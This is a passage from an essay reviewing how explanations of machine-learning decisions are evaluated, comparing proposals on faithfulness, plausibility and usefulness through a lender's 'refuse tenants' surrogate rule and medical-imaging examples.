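| Elimination | The decision stays the same without the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant | Fails, because it treats length of stay as irrelevant |
| Probability | Another rule, such as map, holds with at least a chosen probability | Passes with map on the records |

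The elimination rule works best here because it tests which features the model needs. Sullivan knows of no experimental test for the rule. The sufficiency metric described earlier is close to being one.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably fail as minimalist idealisations. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan thinks even 80% agreement may be too low for someone who wants the actual cause of a decision, although a rule that usually holds may be enough for a developer looking for bugs or bias.

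Using several imperfect explanations together might help, just as chemists use two incompatible models of how atoms bond. But someone would have to decide what to do when the explanations conflict, and seeing several at once can confuse people. Sullivan suspects this approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

The framework is mainly for researchers who develop explanation methods, though companies could use their findings to choose a method. Its result depends heavily on the explanation's stated purpose. Suppose a lender's model refused an applicant mainly because of her gender. Sullivan would let the lender tell her only about things she can change, provided it presents this as advice and not as the reason for the refusal. A lender could then hide discrimination by saying that its only purpose was advice. Sullivan partly guards against this by having researchers ask what purpose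 an explanation should have. American credit law is stricter because it requires the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal, whatever else it wants to tell her.

### Scoring each quality separately

Other researchers propose scoring several qualities of an explanation separately instead of giving it a single overall judgment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* concludes that plausibility and faithfulness, as current tests measure them, do not necessarily improve together.

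Four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration designed a set of scores for medical devices. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, would have evaluators check an explanation method in this order:

1. **Consistency:** the explanation barely changes after small changes to the input, such as a patient moving slightly.
2. **Plausibility:** it agrees with what experts marked.
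3. **Faithfulness:** it reflects what the model used.
4. **Usefulness:** it helps medical professionals do the task.

This order saves money, because evaluators can check everything except usefulness on existing data. Lago and colleagues leave the pass marks to be set for each application. They tried the first three checks on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of a network to see how much each contributes, did better on plausibility and faithfulness than Eigen CAM, which finds the main patterns in the network's feature maps.

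This order of tests works badly for a model with a hidden fault. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises sick patients from patient information in the background of an image. A faithful heat map would mark the background and score low on plausibility, and an evaluator who rejected it at that point would lose the evidence of the fault. The explanation "refuse tenants" would pass the tests for consistency and plausibility. It would fail only on faithfulness, and only if the evaluator changed tenancy while keeping the other inputs fixed.

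In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose five criteria for systems that explain recommendations in ordinary language, based on earlier research and interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. An explanation should make sense to its user, match the model or evidence it describes, be factually true, agree with accepted professional knowledge and support a responsible decision.

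The clearest proposed test separates simplifying from misleading. An explanation may omit minor factors, or describe the model roughly if the description is labelled as approximate, but it may never give a reason that the model did not use. Experts and the organisation using the system would decide which factors an explanation must always mention. Under this test, "The model refused you because you rent" is unacceptable if the model did not use that fact, even when little is at stake.

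These criteria conflict when a model relies on evidence that no professional would accept. If a network diagnoses arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, a faithful explanation has to mention the tag, which no doctor would accept as a sign of arthritis. The hospital should not use such a network, but the developer needs the faithful explanation to repair it.

### Giving priority to definitions

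Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should put more effort into defining what explanations are for and less into inventing methods, though they don't call for a pause on new methods. They had a language model classify the claims of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. By its classification, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. Tests of faithfulness appeared in 56% and user studies in 11%. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the language model on 88%.

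They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Almost a quarter had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

Their checklist for research papers has five requirements: a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that suits the goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation of that use with people. They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, but possibly not when someone only wants to know whether to rely on an output.

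One objection is that methods also came before theory in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their models getting more accurate, whereas explanation researchers have no such clear signal of progress. This is a good reason to define goals early. But a checklist for papers can't protect an applicant if a lender uses a well-tested method for an untested purpose.

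### One explanation and three readers

None of these researchers discusses the lender's surrogate, so the answers here are inferred from their criteria. Once the lender has changed only tenancy and seen no effect, all the proposals count against telling anyone "the model refused you because you rent". The proposals differ more on the accurate version, "in our records, the model refused every tenant and no owner". Suppose a developer wants to find faults in the model, a loan officer wants to know whether to follow its recommendation, and the applicant wants to know what to change.

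| Proposal | Show the developer? | Show the loan officer? | Show the applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading by region (Jacovi and Goldberg) | Yes | Yes, for applicants like those in the records | No, because buying a home takes her outside the records |
| Causal story readers infer (Jacovi and Goldberg) | Yes, if the developer infers only a correlation | Not if the officer infers a cause | No |
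| SIDEs (Sullivan) | Yes, to look for bias | No | No |
| Renaming (Rudin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum thresholds (Pinto and Paquette) | No | No | No |
| Ordered checks (Lago and colleagues) | Not covered | No | No |
| Five criteria (Meske and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if it is clear that tenancy is not the reason | No, because it would not help her decide what to do |
| Checklist (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | Yes, for a stated use | Only after tests with loan officers | No |

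The case for showing the explanation to the developer is the strongest. It reveals that the model refuses only tenants, which may be unfair whichever feature the model uses. Pinto and Paquette's thresholds seem too strict here, although the developer would need a faithful explanation to repair the model.

The surrogate helps the loan officer little. It agrees with the model on every familiar applicant, whether or not the refusal is sensible, so it can't show when to overrule the model. It has no decision-theoretic value to an ideal officer who already sees the application and the model's decision.

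The applicant should not receive the unfaithful explanation, because she is the person most likely to act on it. The lender can also give her a better explanation that is just as short. By changing one feature at a time, it can find that length of stay determines the decision, and then tell her, "You have lived at your address for less than two years." The choice is harder when a model's real reasons don't fit into a sentence.

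### Where the proposals agree and conflict

Most of these researchers want people to know what an explanation claims, whom it is for and where it fails. Sullivan would check that readers understand an explanation's purpose and limits. Lago and colleagues designed a scorecard that lists the audience, the task and the cases where the method fails. Shanklin and colleagues concluded that the right test of a credit letter's faithfulness depends on what the letter claims. Oh would accept an unfaithful explanation only if its users know where it differs from the model. For "refuse tenants", a suitable note might be: "This rule is for developers only. It matches past decisions, but tenancy does not affect those decisions. The rule fails for long-term tenants and for owners who moved recently."

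A lender that wrote this note and still sent the rule to applicants couldn't call the result an honest mistake. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area between accidental and deliberate deception, where people wilfully ignore or exploit a method's known limits.

The proposals conflict over plausibility. Pinto and Paquette consider it necessary for understanding, and Lago and colleagues check it before faithfulness. Meske and colleagues accept that a good explanation may seem implausible at first, and Jacovi and Goldberg see pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem. The credit-scoring system described earlier, which marked an applicant down for the age of their car, supports the last two positions, because a letter that accurately gave the car's age as a reason might well fail a plausibility check.

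The tests also conflict when a false reason improves decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical heat map that marks punctuation whenever the model is wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues might allow it if people used it only to decide when to rely on the model, but Meske and colleagues would not. The stricter rule seems better here, since a plain warning would work as well.

Nearly all of these tests depend on the researcher, developer or lender to apply them honestly. A loan applicant can't run the model on invented cases, and a lender that wants fewer complaints may prefer a test that compares outputs on old records. Applicants would be better protected if someone independent applied the tests. Lago and colleagues intend their framework partly for regulators, who could take on this role for medical devices.
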